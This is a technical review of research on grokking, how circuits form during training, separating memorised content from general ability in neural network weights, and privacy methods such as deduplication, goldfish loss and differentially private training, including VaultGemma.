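The researchers tested this by transplanting layers. They gave a new network the attention layer and the first half of the MLP from a fully trained one, and set its other weights at random. The new network generalised within 200 steps, without the usual memorisation phase. Transplanting only the attention layer also worked. When they took the layers from step 1,539, which was 400 steps before the original network reached perfect test accuracy, the new network again generalised quickly, though its final accuracy was slightly lower.

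An outsider may therefore be able to extract a useful part of an algorithm from a checkpoint that does not yet use it well. This kind of extraction requires training data for the same task and a network of the same design, but not an understanding of the algorithm.

### How long the delay lasts

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, looked for a formula to predict when a network will generalise. The study covered 384 combinations of task, network width, amount of data, learning rate and weight decay. The networks were simple ones without attention, and each trained for up to 150,000 steps. Of the 356 runs that finished without numerical failure, 297 generalised. For these, the number of steps before generalisation roughly followed

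$$T \propto H^{-0.27}\, D^{-2.04}\, \eta^{-0.50}\, \lambda^{-0.64}$$

Here $H$ is the width of the network, $D$ the share of all possible pairs in the training set, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Doubling the data cuts the delay by about three quarters, while doubling the width cuts it by only 17%. Raising the weight decay tenfold makes the network generalise about four times sooner.

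The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time, and it probably does not hold for smaller amounts of data. It implies that using 29% of the pairs instead of 30% would lengthen the delay by about 7%. Power and colleagues measured a far larger increase in that range, 40% to 50%, though they used a different task and a different kind of network.

Kataria also suggests that networks trained with a weight decay below about 1 tend to keep relying on memorised answers however long they train. Nearly all the runs with a weight decay of 1 or more generalised, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. But many runs with a weight decay below 1 did generalise, and training was limited to 150,000 steps, so the others might have generalised later. Power and colleagues' network for division, trained without weight decay, needed almost a million steps to generalise, so this study would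 have counted it as a failure.

Nanda and colleagues' networks, by contrast, never generalised without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages memorising). One possible reason is that Nanda and colleagues used all the training pairs in every step, whereas Power and colleagues usually trained on small random batches and found that the resulting noise helps networks generalise.

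Someone with several checkpoints may be able to judge progress roughly from the total size of the weights, without knowing anything about the algorithm. Kataria tracked this size in 14 runs with a clear delay between memorising and generalising. It fell in all of them, and by the time the network generalised it was typically 42% of its value when the network finished memorising. Networks whose weights shrank faster generalised sooner.

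### Networks that never generalise

For some tasks and settings, no checkpoint contains a general method. Power and colleagues' networks never learned the operation $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97 within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. As far as the researchers could tell, the networks had only memorised the training entries.

In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) report that a network's size can also prevent it from generalising. They trained transformers on single-digit addition and subtraction, leaving out the four sums that combine 5 and 7. The smallest model, with about 1,500 parameters, answered all four correctly in each of ten attempts. Three larger models, with 5,000 to 10.6 million parameters, got them wrong every time. When they added 50 facts about capital cities to the training data, none of the models could answer the missing sums. The largest still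 failed after 1.5 million steps.

This is weak evidence that larger models cannot learn a general method. The test had only four held-out sums, and the smallest model had not learned general addition either, since it got every sum wrong when the numbers went up to 19. The researchers used a weight decay of 0.1 or none, a range in which many of Kataria's networks failed. Even Kataria's smallest networks had about 100,000 parameters, nearly 70 times as many as the model that succeeded here, and the wider ones generalised slightly sooner.

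### Right answers without the expected method

A sudden rise in test accuracy does not show which algorithm a network has learned. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to answer two-step questions, such as when Barack's wife was born. The training data contained 40,000 single facts about invented entities, and two-step questions that combined all but 2,000 of them. The networks were tested on two-step questions that used those 2,000 facts.

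The expected method is to work out the intermediate answer, Michelle, in the middle layers and then look up her year of birth. To check for this method, the researchers decoded the middle layers' activations as if they were the network's final output. In an ordinary run, the network learned its training questions in about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to produce the correct intermediate answers to the test questions, but its final answers did not settle until after a million steps. As in the addition network, part of the algorithm was visible in the activations long before the answers were right.

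He and colleagues then added training questions that used the 2,000 facts, but only in the second step. Test accuracy still rose late and suddenly, as in grokking, but this time the correct answers did not come from a correct intermediate answer in the middle layers. When they trained this network on 2,000 new facts, it memorised them but could not combine them with what it had already learned.

The decoding method might miss an intermediate answer stored in an unfamiliar form, but the network's failure on new facts also suggests that it lacked the expected algorithm. Networks that did use the algorithm had only partly learned it, and could often use a new fact in the first step of a question but not in the second.

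In another experiment, the added questions used the 2,000 facts in both positions, and the expected method formed within 300,000 steps, without the long delay. A network can therefore learn this algorithm without grokking, and grokking does not prove that a network has learned it.

### When circuits appear in language models

Researchers have followed a few simple circuits through the pretraining of language models. The best known contains induction heads, which work much like the extracted program for copying strings. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a document and "Ada" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier "Ada" and helps the model predict "Lovelace". The induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer to record which token came just before each position.

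In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Induction heads appeared in most of the models soon after 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through training. The researchers also studied sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to", which the model should continue with "Anna". The heads that copy the right name appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, at about the time the models learned the task or just before.

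Individual heads did not keep their roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Another, which helped the model continue sequences such as numbers and days of the week, lost this ability near the end of training, just as a different head gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed about the same.

Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm that the finished 160-million-parameter model uses to choose the name, then tested whether earlier checkpoints used it too. The algorithm finds the name that occurs twice, directs attention away from it, and copies the other name. For each step at each checkpoint, they disrupted the heads responsible and measured what share of the relevant effect on the answer those heads accounted for. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step.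 It stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed, even while individual heads changed roles. The evidence covers one family of models and an easy task, and the researchers warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) finds a similarly early start for induction heads in a model trained on ten times as much text. Xu ran checkpoints of three models on 2,000 sequences of random tokens, each containing a pair of tokens and then the first token of the pair again. An attention head counted as an induction head if, at the end of the sequence, it paid at least 50 times as much attention to the token it should copy as to other positions.

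The finished OLMo 1B has three such heads. Two already met the threshold after 10 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the way through training, and the third met it only at the last checkpoint. Someone with the early checkpoint could have found most of the final circuit, but would not have known which heads would last or that another would later meet the threshold.

### Does an early circuit still describe the finished model?

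Xu compared the induction heads at the first checkpoint where any appeared with those in the finished model. In all three models, only about a third of the heads found at either point were present at both. In OLMo 1B, the difference came entirely from heads that joined later. In Pythia 1B and OLMoE, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, strong early heads also stopped behaving as induction heads.

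Xu measured how switching off attention heads in Pythia changed how often it predicted the right token. Early in training, switching off three induction heads lowered its accuracy by 10.2 percentage points. By the end, those heads attended mostly to the first token of the text, and switching them off made no meaningful difference.

One of OLMoE's strongest early heads had instead begun to attend to earlier copies of the current token, which is part of the same algorithm. Switching it off in the finished model still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large drop because these models started from only 4% to 5% on this artificial test. A list of heads from an early checkpoint can therefore include heads that no longer help with the task, and searching the finished model for the original attention pattern can miss heads that still do.

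Together with Tigges and colleagues' results, this suggests that an early description of an algorithm's steps may stay accurate longer than an early map of its circuit.

Even a map drawn from the final checkpoint may describe only some of a model's answers. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B on six tasks, including addition and the choice between two names. For each of 500 examples per task, they selected the 10% of attention heads and MLPs that seemed to matter most, which they called $C_i$. The shared circuit $S$ consisted of the components selected for at least 95% of the examples. They measured reuse as the average share of each example's components that belonged to it:

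$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. It then fell, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens, and stayed between 0% and 26% for the rest of the main stage of pretraining. The important components therefore varied more from one example to the next as training went on.

High reuse early in training does not show that the model already had a clear algorithm. Its accuracy on addition and several other tasks was close to chance until the cooldown, so there was little ability for a circuit to explain. In other models, Li and Subramani found that removing the shared circuit for one task often reduced performance on a different task about as much. The model probably needs some of the shared components to process almost any text.

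The task of choosing between two names gives a better comparison, because the model could do it much earlier. From 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage, removing a larger version of the shared circuit, based on the top 30% of components, reduced accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size, by 50% to 70% of the model's normal accuracy. After the cooldown, the difference was only 9% to 13%, even though each checkpoint had its own newly identified circuit. Cooldown can therefore change how much a model depends on a circuit that had been important for almost all of pretraining. Anyone who identifies a circuit before cooldown needs to repeat the interventions on the finished model before relying on the description.

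## Whether memorised content and general computation can be separated in the weights

In small networks trained on data with deliberate errors, researchers can remove most of what the networks have memorised and keep the general rule. In language models, they can suppress much of the memorised text, but the same edits damage the models' arithmetic and recall of facts.

### Addition with deliberately wrong answers

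Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units to add modulo 97. They used half of the 9,409 possible pairs and replaced the answers to 35% of these with random numbers. The network can give these random answers only by memorising them, so its accuracy on those pairs measures memorisation. Accuracy on held-out pairs measures generalisation. Without regularisation, the network scored nearly 100% on both.

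As in Nanda and colleagues' addition network, the general method relies on waves, so a unit that takes part in it should have weights that rise and fall at a single frequency. Doshi and colleagues scored each unit by

$$\text{IPR} = \sum_j s_j^2$$

Here $s_j$ is the share of the unit's weight strength at frequency $j$, and IPR stands for inverse participation ratio. The IPR is 1 if all the strength is at one frequency and 1/97 if it is spread evenly over 97 frequencies. The units fell into two groups, one with high IPR and one with low.

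When the researchers removed units one at a time, starting with the lowest scores, the network stopped giving the memorised false answers but still added correctly. When they started with the highest scores, it could no longer add held-out pairs but still gave the false answers. So in this network, different units did the memorising and the adding.

Weight decay changed the balance between the two groups:

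| Weight decay | Held-out pairs | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all correct | Nearly all memorised |
| 5 | Nearly all correct | Some memorised |
| 15 | Nearly all correct | Almost none memorised |
| 20 | Learned, then lost | Not memorised |

At a weight decay of 15, almost all the units had high scores, and the network gave true answers even for pairs that had false answers in its training data. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had a similar effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output, instead left the low-scoring units in place and reduced their output. Someone inspecting the weights might therefore find traces of false answers that the network no longer gives.

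With regularisation, the network first learned both the rule and the false answers, then abruptly lost the false answers, much as in the cleanup phase of grokking. They would still be recoverable from a checkpoint saved before then.

This clean result depends on two unusual conditions. The researchers knew what the general solution looked like, so they could score each unit against it. The memorised answers also contradicted the rule, whereas a memorised paragraph mostly follows the general patterns of its language.

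### Why a sharp direction can look flat

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does not require knowing the algorithm the network has learned. Loss curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move in a given direction. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance $\varepsilon$ in a direction with curvature $h$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}h\varepsilon^2$. Earlier studies found that memorised examples tend to have high curvature in some directions. Reproducing an exact passage depends on precise weights, so a small change can disrupt it.

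A direction that is sharper than another for a single memorised example can be flatter when curvature is averaged over many examples. Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 examples, each with its own direction in which the curvature is 200 for that example and zero for the others, and that all the examples also depend on one shared direction, with a curvature of 2 for each. The average curvature is then 0.2 in each example's own direction and 2 in the shared one. An example's own direction therefore has 100 times the curvature of the shared direction for that example, but a tenth of it on average.

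Merullo and colleagues therefore expected the flattest directions, averaged over a large sample of data, to contain most of the memorised detail.

### Ranking the parts of a weight matrix

Computing the full curvature of a large network is impractical. A weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million weights, and describing how each pair of them affects the loss takes a trillion numbers. Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which needs only two matrices of a million numbers each:

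$$A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^\top]$$

Here $a$ is the input to the weight matrix and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. $A$ records which input directions are common and strong, and $G$ records which output directions affect the loss most. Each matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, with a strength for each. If $v_j$ is an input direction with strength $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ an output direction with strength $\lambda_i$, the weight matrix $W$ splits exactly into components:

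$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad \text{curvature of component } (i,j) \approx \lambda_i \mu_j$$

The coefficient $C_{ij}$ is the amount of the corresponding component in $W$. A component ranks high if the network often receives inputs along $v_j$ and its loss is sensitive to outputs along $u_i$.

The edit keeps components, starting with the highest-ranked, until their curvatures add up to at least a chosen share of the total, and sets the coefficients of the rest to zero. For example, if the output strengths are 0.9 and 0.1 and the input strengths are 0.8 and 0.2, the four components have curvatures of 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02. A threshold of 60% keeps only the first, and a threshold of 75% keeps the first two.

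Merullo and colleagues estimated $A$ and $G$ for OLMo 2 7B from about 20 million tokens. In one late layer, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the input directions 23% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly. This difference is consistent with their idea, but both kinds of text activate directions at both ends of the ranking.

### What the edit removes

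The researchers then edited three of the model's 32 layers, keeping 60% of the curvature in two of the three MLP weight matrices in each. They gave the model 64 tokens from passages it had memorised and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 48. They also tested whether it could supply the last eight tokens of famous historical quotations.

They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, a method that uses a list of memorised passages to learn which individual MLP weights to switch off. They also compared it with singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks components by their size in the weight matrix without using the data. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

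| OLMo 2 7B | Memorised passages reproduced | Quotations reproduced | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

BalancedSubnet had trained on passages like those in the first column but not on quotations, and it removed far fewer of the quotations. The curvature edit can rank the components without a list of passages, but the researchers used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit and how much to remove.

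The SVD edit did almost as well, so these results do not show that curvature is the only useful ranking. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model, where it left 27.7% of the quotations, compared with 39.6% for SVD.

Exact-match tests with greedy decoding can miss text that a model still holds, so the results also don't show that the memorised text is gone. When Merullo and colleagues varied where the prompt began and ended, the average longest match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They also expect further training to bring some memorised text back.

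The image experiment gives stronger evidence of separation, because each image with a memorised false label also has a true one. The researchers gave random labels to 10% of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained an image classifier with 86 million parameters on the result. They then edited its first and last layers, keeping 75% of the curvature. After the edit, the classifier gave the false label for 3.5% of the falsely labelled images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on held-out images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, compared with 77.2% for a classifier trained without false labels. The original classifier therefore had general knowledge that the memorised labels were overriding.

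### What else the edit damages

In the language model, the loss of performance varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93% to 99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66% to 74% |
| Reproducing memorised text | 3% to 16% |

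In one word problem about sheep, the edited model set out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On factual questions, accuracy fell most for facts that rarely appear in text. It fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies but barely changed for the largest cities of countries.

The loss of rare facts fits the idea that flat components store specific items. The loss of arithmetic is harder to interpret, because the model may look up memorised sums or may have a precise general procedure that it uses on few inputs. Merullo and colleagues say they cannot distinguish the two from their results.

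Averaging curvature over all tokens would hide a rarely used component whether it computes or stores. If only one token in 1,000 requires a sum, the curvature of a component that carries tens would be diluted a thousandfold, just like that of a component that stores a single telephone number. This problem does not arise in the small addition networks, because every training example uses the algorithm. Ranking components by curvature therefore separates widely used components from rarely used ones, which only partly matches the distinction between computing and storing.

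### Testing the idea with exact measurements

K-FAC approximates Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's output depends on its weights. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) calculated it exactly, one layer at a time, in a small image classifier. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to its 50,000 training photographs. When they kept only the top 45 or so directions in the first layer, the classifier did almost as well as before on photographs but recognised fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, performance on photographs and noise rose together as they kept more directions, so no cut-off separated the two.

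In a second experiment, the researchers gave 10% of the photographs false labels. Across the whole network, the top directions favoured the true labels only when the researchers calculated them from correctly labelled images alone. When they included the falsely labelled images, the separation remained only in some individual layers. A developer who does not know which examples the network has memorised may therefore get a less useful ranking of directions.

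Bernstein and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the loss of general abilities. In their simplified linear model, each of $n$ training examples has $r$ useful features and $d$ "barcode" features, random numbers with a variance of 1 that identify the example but say nothing about the right answer. A useful feature blends into the barcodes if its variance is below

$$1 + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}}$$

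With 1,100 examples, 100 useful features and 250 barcodes, the limit is 1.5. Discarding the weakest directions would also discard part of any useful feature below that limit.

The same researchers compared an edited network with earlier checkpoints from its training. They trained small transformers to work out an unfamiliar linear rule from examples in the prompt. The networks first became good at new rules, then got worse as they memorised the rules in their training set. Keeping only the top directions in one MLP of the finished network recovered about half of the lost ability. The network had therefore kept part of its earlier general method, which later memorisation had hidden. The same edit to an attention layer made performance worse.

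Curvature may also help identify when memorisation begins. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that as an image generator started to memorise, curvature on held-out images reached a minimum and began to rise, even though the held-out loss was still falling. A developer could stop training when curvature starts to rise, but the rise does not show how often the model will copy any particular image.

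### Does memorised text have a location?

Another approach is to look for the layers, attention heads or units that hold a particular passage. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) compared 442 paragraphs that GPT-Neo 125M could complete with thousands that it could not. The memorised paragraphs had larger gradients in the lower layers, where one attention head stood out. It attended mostly to rare words, and changing one such word in the prompt could ruin almost the whole continuation. Adjusting only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients suppressed the memorised paragraphs at least as well as adjusting every weight, while adjusting a random 0.1% did not work.

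A successful edit does not prove that the text was stored where the edit took place, because an edit can block the text's output without changing the weights that store it. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested location directly. They trained a small, known set of weights to memorise a new sentence, then tested how well five methods could find those weights. When the set made up 0.1% of the candidate weights, the best method's shortlist of 0.5% of the candidates included over 80% of the set in three of four models.

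The results were less precise for text memorised during ordinary pretraining. Switching off the 0.5% of MLP units that the best method selected for one passage in Pythia 6.9B lowered accuracy on that passage by 57.7 percentage points, and on other memorised passages by 14.7 points. In GPT-2 XL, erasing one postal address also damaged others. The method may have chosen the wrong units, or the model may use the same units for several addresses. Removing units across many layers erased much more of a passage than removing the same number from almost any single layer.

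Studies also disagree about which layers matter most for memorisation. Work on image classifiers often points to the later layers, while Stoehr and colleagues point to the lower ones, as do Eichin and colleagues in Pythia. Yet according to *Guess or Recall?* (2025), Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) offers the possible explanation that early layers prepare the memorised text and later layers turn it into output. If so, an edit at either stage would stop the recitation.

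Dankers and Titov (*Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, 2024) suggest that the answer also depends on the task. They fine-tuned language models on 12 classification tasks with 15% of the labels changed, then used four methods to locate the memorised labels. The methods did not always agree. Overall, memorisation built up gradually through the layers, and the deeper layers mattered more for tasks on which the model generalised better.

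#### Removing attention heads

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) switched off 729 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads, which they chose because the model could predict Wikipedia text without them. The number of memorised passages the model could complete from 32 tokens fell from 5,540 to 473, and its perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text improved slightly. Switching off heads chosen with a different benchmark also suppressed memorised text, so the researchers conclude that memorisation is spread over many heads.

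The control experiment weakens the result as evidence about where the text is stored. With 729 random heads switched off, the model could recite even fewer passages, 330, but its general performance was ruined. Exact recitation is fragile, so removing more than half the heads would probably disrupt it wherever the text was stored. The selected heads differed from random ones mainly in that the model could still predict Wikipedia text without them.

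The edited model also kept traces of the memorised text. On memorised passages, the gap between its two most likely tokens fell by half, but was still more than twice as large as on other text.

### When recitation uses general abilities

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) argue that memorised content may not be stored separately in the weights. They continued training two copies of a Pythia model from the same checkpoint, adding new passages to the data for only one. The copy trained without the passages could predict about a quarter of the tokens that the other had memorised.

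For the remaining tokens, they transferred activations from the copy that had memorised the passages to the one that had not. In most layers, the second copy's own weights could reproduce more than half of the effect on the next token. In a few low layers they reproduced only about 30%, which suggests that those layers hold more of the information specific to the passages. But changing a single component almost never made the second copy produce four memorised tokens in a row. A memorised passage may therefore consist of scattered hints, with the model's general knowledge of language supplying the rest.

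This would also explain what happened when they inserted passages at training steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000. The later checkpoints memorised longer stretches after the same number of repetitions, as expected if a model that predicts language better needs fewer hints. If so, separating memorised text from general ability would become harder as the model improves, though the researchers did not test this directly.

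Huang, Yang and Potts also tested both the targeted fine-tuning used by Stoehr and colleagues and fine-tuning of all the weights. Of the passages supposedly removed, 22% could still be extracted in full with the original prompts, and 56% with slightly altered prompts.

### Training a model to keep them apart

*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) shows that how cleanly memorised text can be removed depends on the type of text. They trained small models on simple children's stories and repeated either 100 ordinary stories or 100 stories with random tokens attached. They could then remove the random tokens with little damage to the model, but removing the ordinary stories did more harm. This helps explain why separation was clean in Doshi and colleagues' network but has been difficult in language models. Ordinary text depends on the general patterns a model learns, while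 false answers and random tokens have little in common with them.

The researchers first tried to separate memorised content from general computation during training, by letting repeated text change only one set of units and all other text change only another. The resulting model was worse at predicting new text, and removing the units trained on repeated text made it worse still, because the two sets had come to depend on each other.

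Their more successful method trains shared units on every document and also gives each document its own small group of units, which are active only when the model trains on that document. Training on other documents keeps overwriting a document's details in the shared units but not in its own group, so the details build up there. The developer can switch the group off after training.

In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off these groups closed more than half of the gap between the loss on repeated text and the loss on unseen text, and the models still predicted new text as well as normally trained ones. The remaining gap shows that the shared units hold some of the repeated text. The method requires the developer to recognise repeated copies of a document during training, although it tolerated errors in up to 10% of the labels. It can't be applied to a model that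 has already finished training.

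## Protecting personal data at each stage of training

Developers can keep personal data out of the training set, limit how strongly each record affects the weights, or try to remove a record's influence from the finished model. Only differentially private training puts a mathematical limit on what the model can reveal about a record. The other methods reduce extraction in tests, but each can fail in known ways.

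### Before training: duplicates and filters

Deduplication removes repeated text from the training data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, on average, a passage with ten copies in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. They then compared two models of the same size, one trained on a large web corpus and the other on the same corpus without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. In a million samples from each, the model trained on the deduplicated corpus produced about a twentieth as much training text.

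Passages that occur only once in the training data are also harder to recognise as training data when they appear in a model's output. Two of the three membership tests that Kandpal and colleagues tried worked considerably worse on the model trained on deduplicated data. The third, which compares the model with a second language model, worked almost as well.

When they search for repeated passages, deduplication programs usually look for exact matches, so they miss copies with small differences. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 books, each with an artificial 100-token passage inserted. They then scored how well a membership test could tell these passages from similar ones left out of the data, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

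| Copies inserted in each book | Score |
|---|---|
| One | 0.59 |
| Ten, with 32 tokens replaced in each copy after the first | 0.68 |
| Ten, with 4 tokens replaced in each copy after the first | 0.87 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |

Four evenly spaced replacements were enough to get the copies past a filter that removes exact repeats of 50 tokens. According to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), a later version of the work, published in *Nature Communications*, found that copies with 10% of their text changed keep 60% to 80% of the effect of exact copies. This matters for personal data because a customer's address may appear in hundreds of emails that differ only in the greeting and the date.

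Perfect deduplication would still leave one copy of everything. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) warns that deduplication does not remove bank passwords or medical records. One copy may be enough for extraction. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) extracted unique secrets, such as credit card numbers, from models trained without precautions against memorisation.

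Filters are meant to remove the personal data itself. They work best on items with a recognisable format, such as email addresses, and less well on a sentence about a neighbour's illness. Even a filter that catches 99% of a million addresses leaves 10,000 in the data. Borkar and colleagues add that some uses, such as health care, may require personal data. Their deletion experiment also showed that removing some people's addresses can expose other people's.

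### During training: placement, stopping and skipped tokens

Developers who must train on sensitive records can place them early in training, since the Hubble models forgot text inserted in the first quarter of training. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) also found that the most recent examples are the most vulnerable, and suggests concentrating other protections on them. Forgetting requires a training set large enough for thousands of steps to pass between the last training step on an example and the model's release. Early placement fails if copies of the records appear later in the data.

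Stopping training early also helps, as it does with image generators. In one of Kandpal and colleagues' language models, doubling the number of passes through the data roughly tripled how often the model repeated training text. This was true for nearly any number of copies of a passage, so duplicated passages are still at greater risk when training stops early.

Another approach is to leave some tokens out of the loss. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) introduced the goldfish loss:

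$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{L} G_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_L$ are the tokens of a training passage, $G_i$ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens not skipped. The skipped tokens still serve as context, but the model is never trained to predict them. A fixed rule skips the same tokens each time the passage appears, so repeating the passage does not train the model to predict them either. To reproduce the passage, the model has to predict every skipped token from the general patterns of language it has learned.

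*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested this on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, skipping 2% of tokens during training. The researchers gave each model the first 50 tokens of a book passage and measured how much of the next 500 it reproduced in the right order. After 128 exposures, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 out of 1 on most passages, while the models trained with skipped tokens stayed below 0.4. These models performed about as well as the ordinary ones on standard benchmarks, or better.

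The method protects long passages better than short ones. If a telephone number takes up ten tokens and the method has a 2% chance of skipping each, there is an 82% chance that it skips none of them. Skipping a quarter of all tokens would reduce this to about 6%, but the model would then learn from less of its data. The method is also weaker when the data contains near-copies, because if it skips different tokens in two versions of a record, the model can learn from each version what is missing from the other.

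### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let $M$ be the training procedure, including its random choices. For every set $S$ of possible results, the procedure must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, so smaller values mean stronger privacy. The number $\delta$ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the ratio exceeds that limit.

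Suppose someone believes there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that a developer trained on a certain person's record. Ignoring $\delta$, nothing they learn from the model can multiply those odds by more than $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 2$, this factor is about 7.4, so the odds rise to at most 7.4 to 99, a probability of about 7%. A starting belief of 50% could rise to 88%. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor is almost 3,000, and a 1% belief could rise to 97%.

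The usual algorithm is a modified form of gradient descent called DP-SGD. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, set out its steps:

1. Choose a random batch, including each example independently with the same probability.
2. Compute a separate gradient for every example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length is more than 1, shrink it to 1 without changing its direction. For example, (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
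4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise to the total for each weight.
5. Update the weights with the noisy total.

In symbols, the update to the weights $\theta$ at step $t$ is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\left(\sum_{i \in B_t} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \|g_i\|)} + \xi_t\right), \qquad \xi_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $B_t$ the batch, $g_i$ the gradient for example $i$, and $\xi_t$ the noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each weight. Clipping limits each example's contribution to the total to at most 1, and the noise hides a contribution of that size. A pattern shared by thousands of examples adds up to far more than the noise, so the model can still learn it.

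Each training step reveals a little more about the examples it uses, so the developer also has to account for the total privacy loss. The total grows with the number of steps and with each example's chance of being in a batch, and it shrinks as the noise increases. Developers usually choose the total they will accept and then work out how much noise they need.

### A language model trained this way

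Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. It used the same 13-trillion-token data mixture as the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which was trained without differential privacy. Training took 100,000 steps. Each batch contained about 518,000 sequences, because large batches make the noise added for privacy small relative to what the model learns. The guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$, with $\delta$ at most about one in nine billion.

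This guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the accounting treats repeated sequences as separate records. In differential privacy, the limit for several records together is the sum of their separate limits. Someone whose details appear in three sequences therefore has a guarantee of only $\varepsilon = 6$, again ignoring $\delta$. An observer's estimate of the probability that the developer used those sequences could then rise from 1% to 80%.

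VaultGemma's developers ran a discoverable extraction test, prompting the model with 50-token prefixes from about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50 tokens. They found no exact matches and no near matches within a 10% edit distance. The same kind of test detected memorisation in every ordinary Gemma model, including Gemma 2, which shared VaultGemma's data and filters. Finding no matches is still compatible with a true rate of up to about three in a million. An attacker could also try other prompts, but the mathematical guarantee does not depend on the prompt.

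The cost in quality is large:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing the likeliest ending to a text | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The developers say the model performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. Gemma 3 is also a newer design, so privacy may not explain the whole gap.

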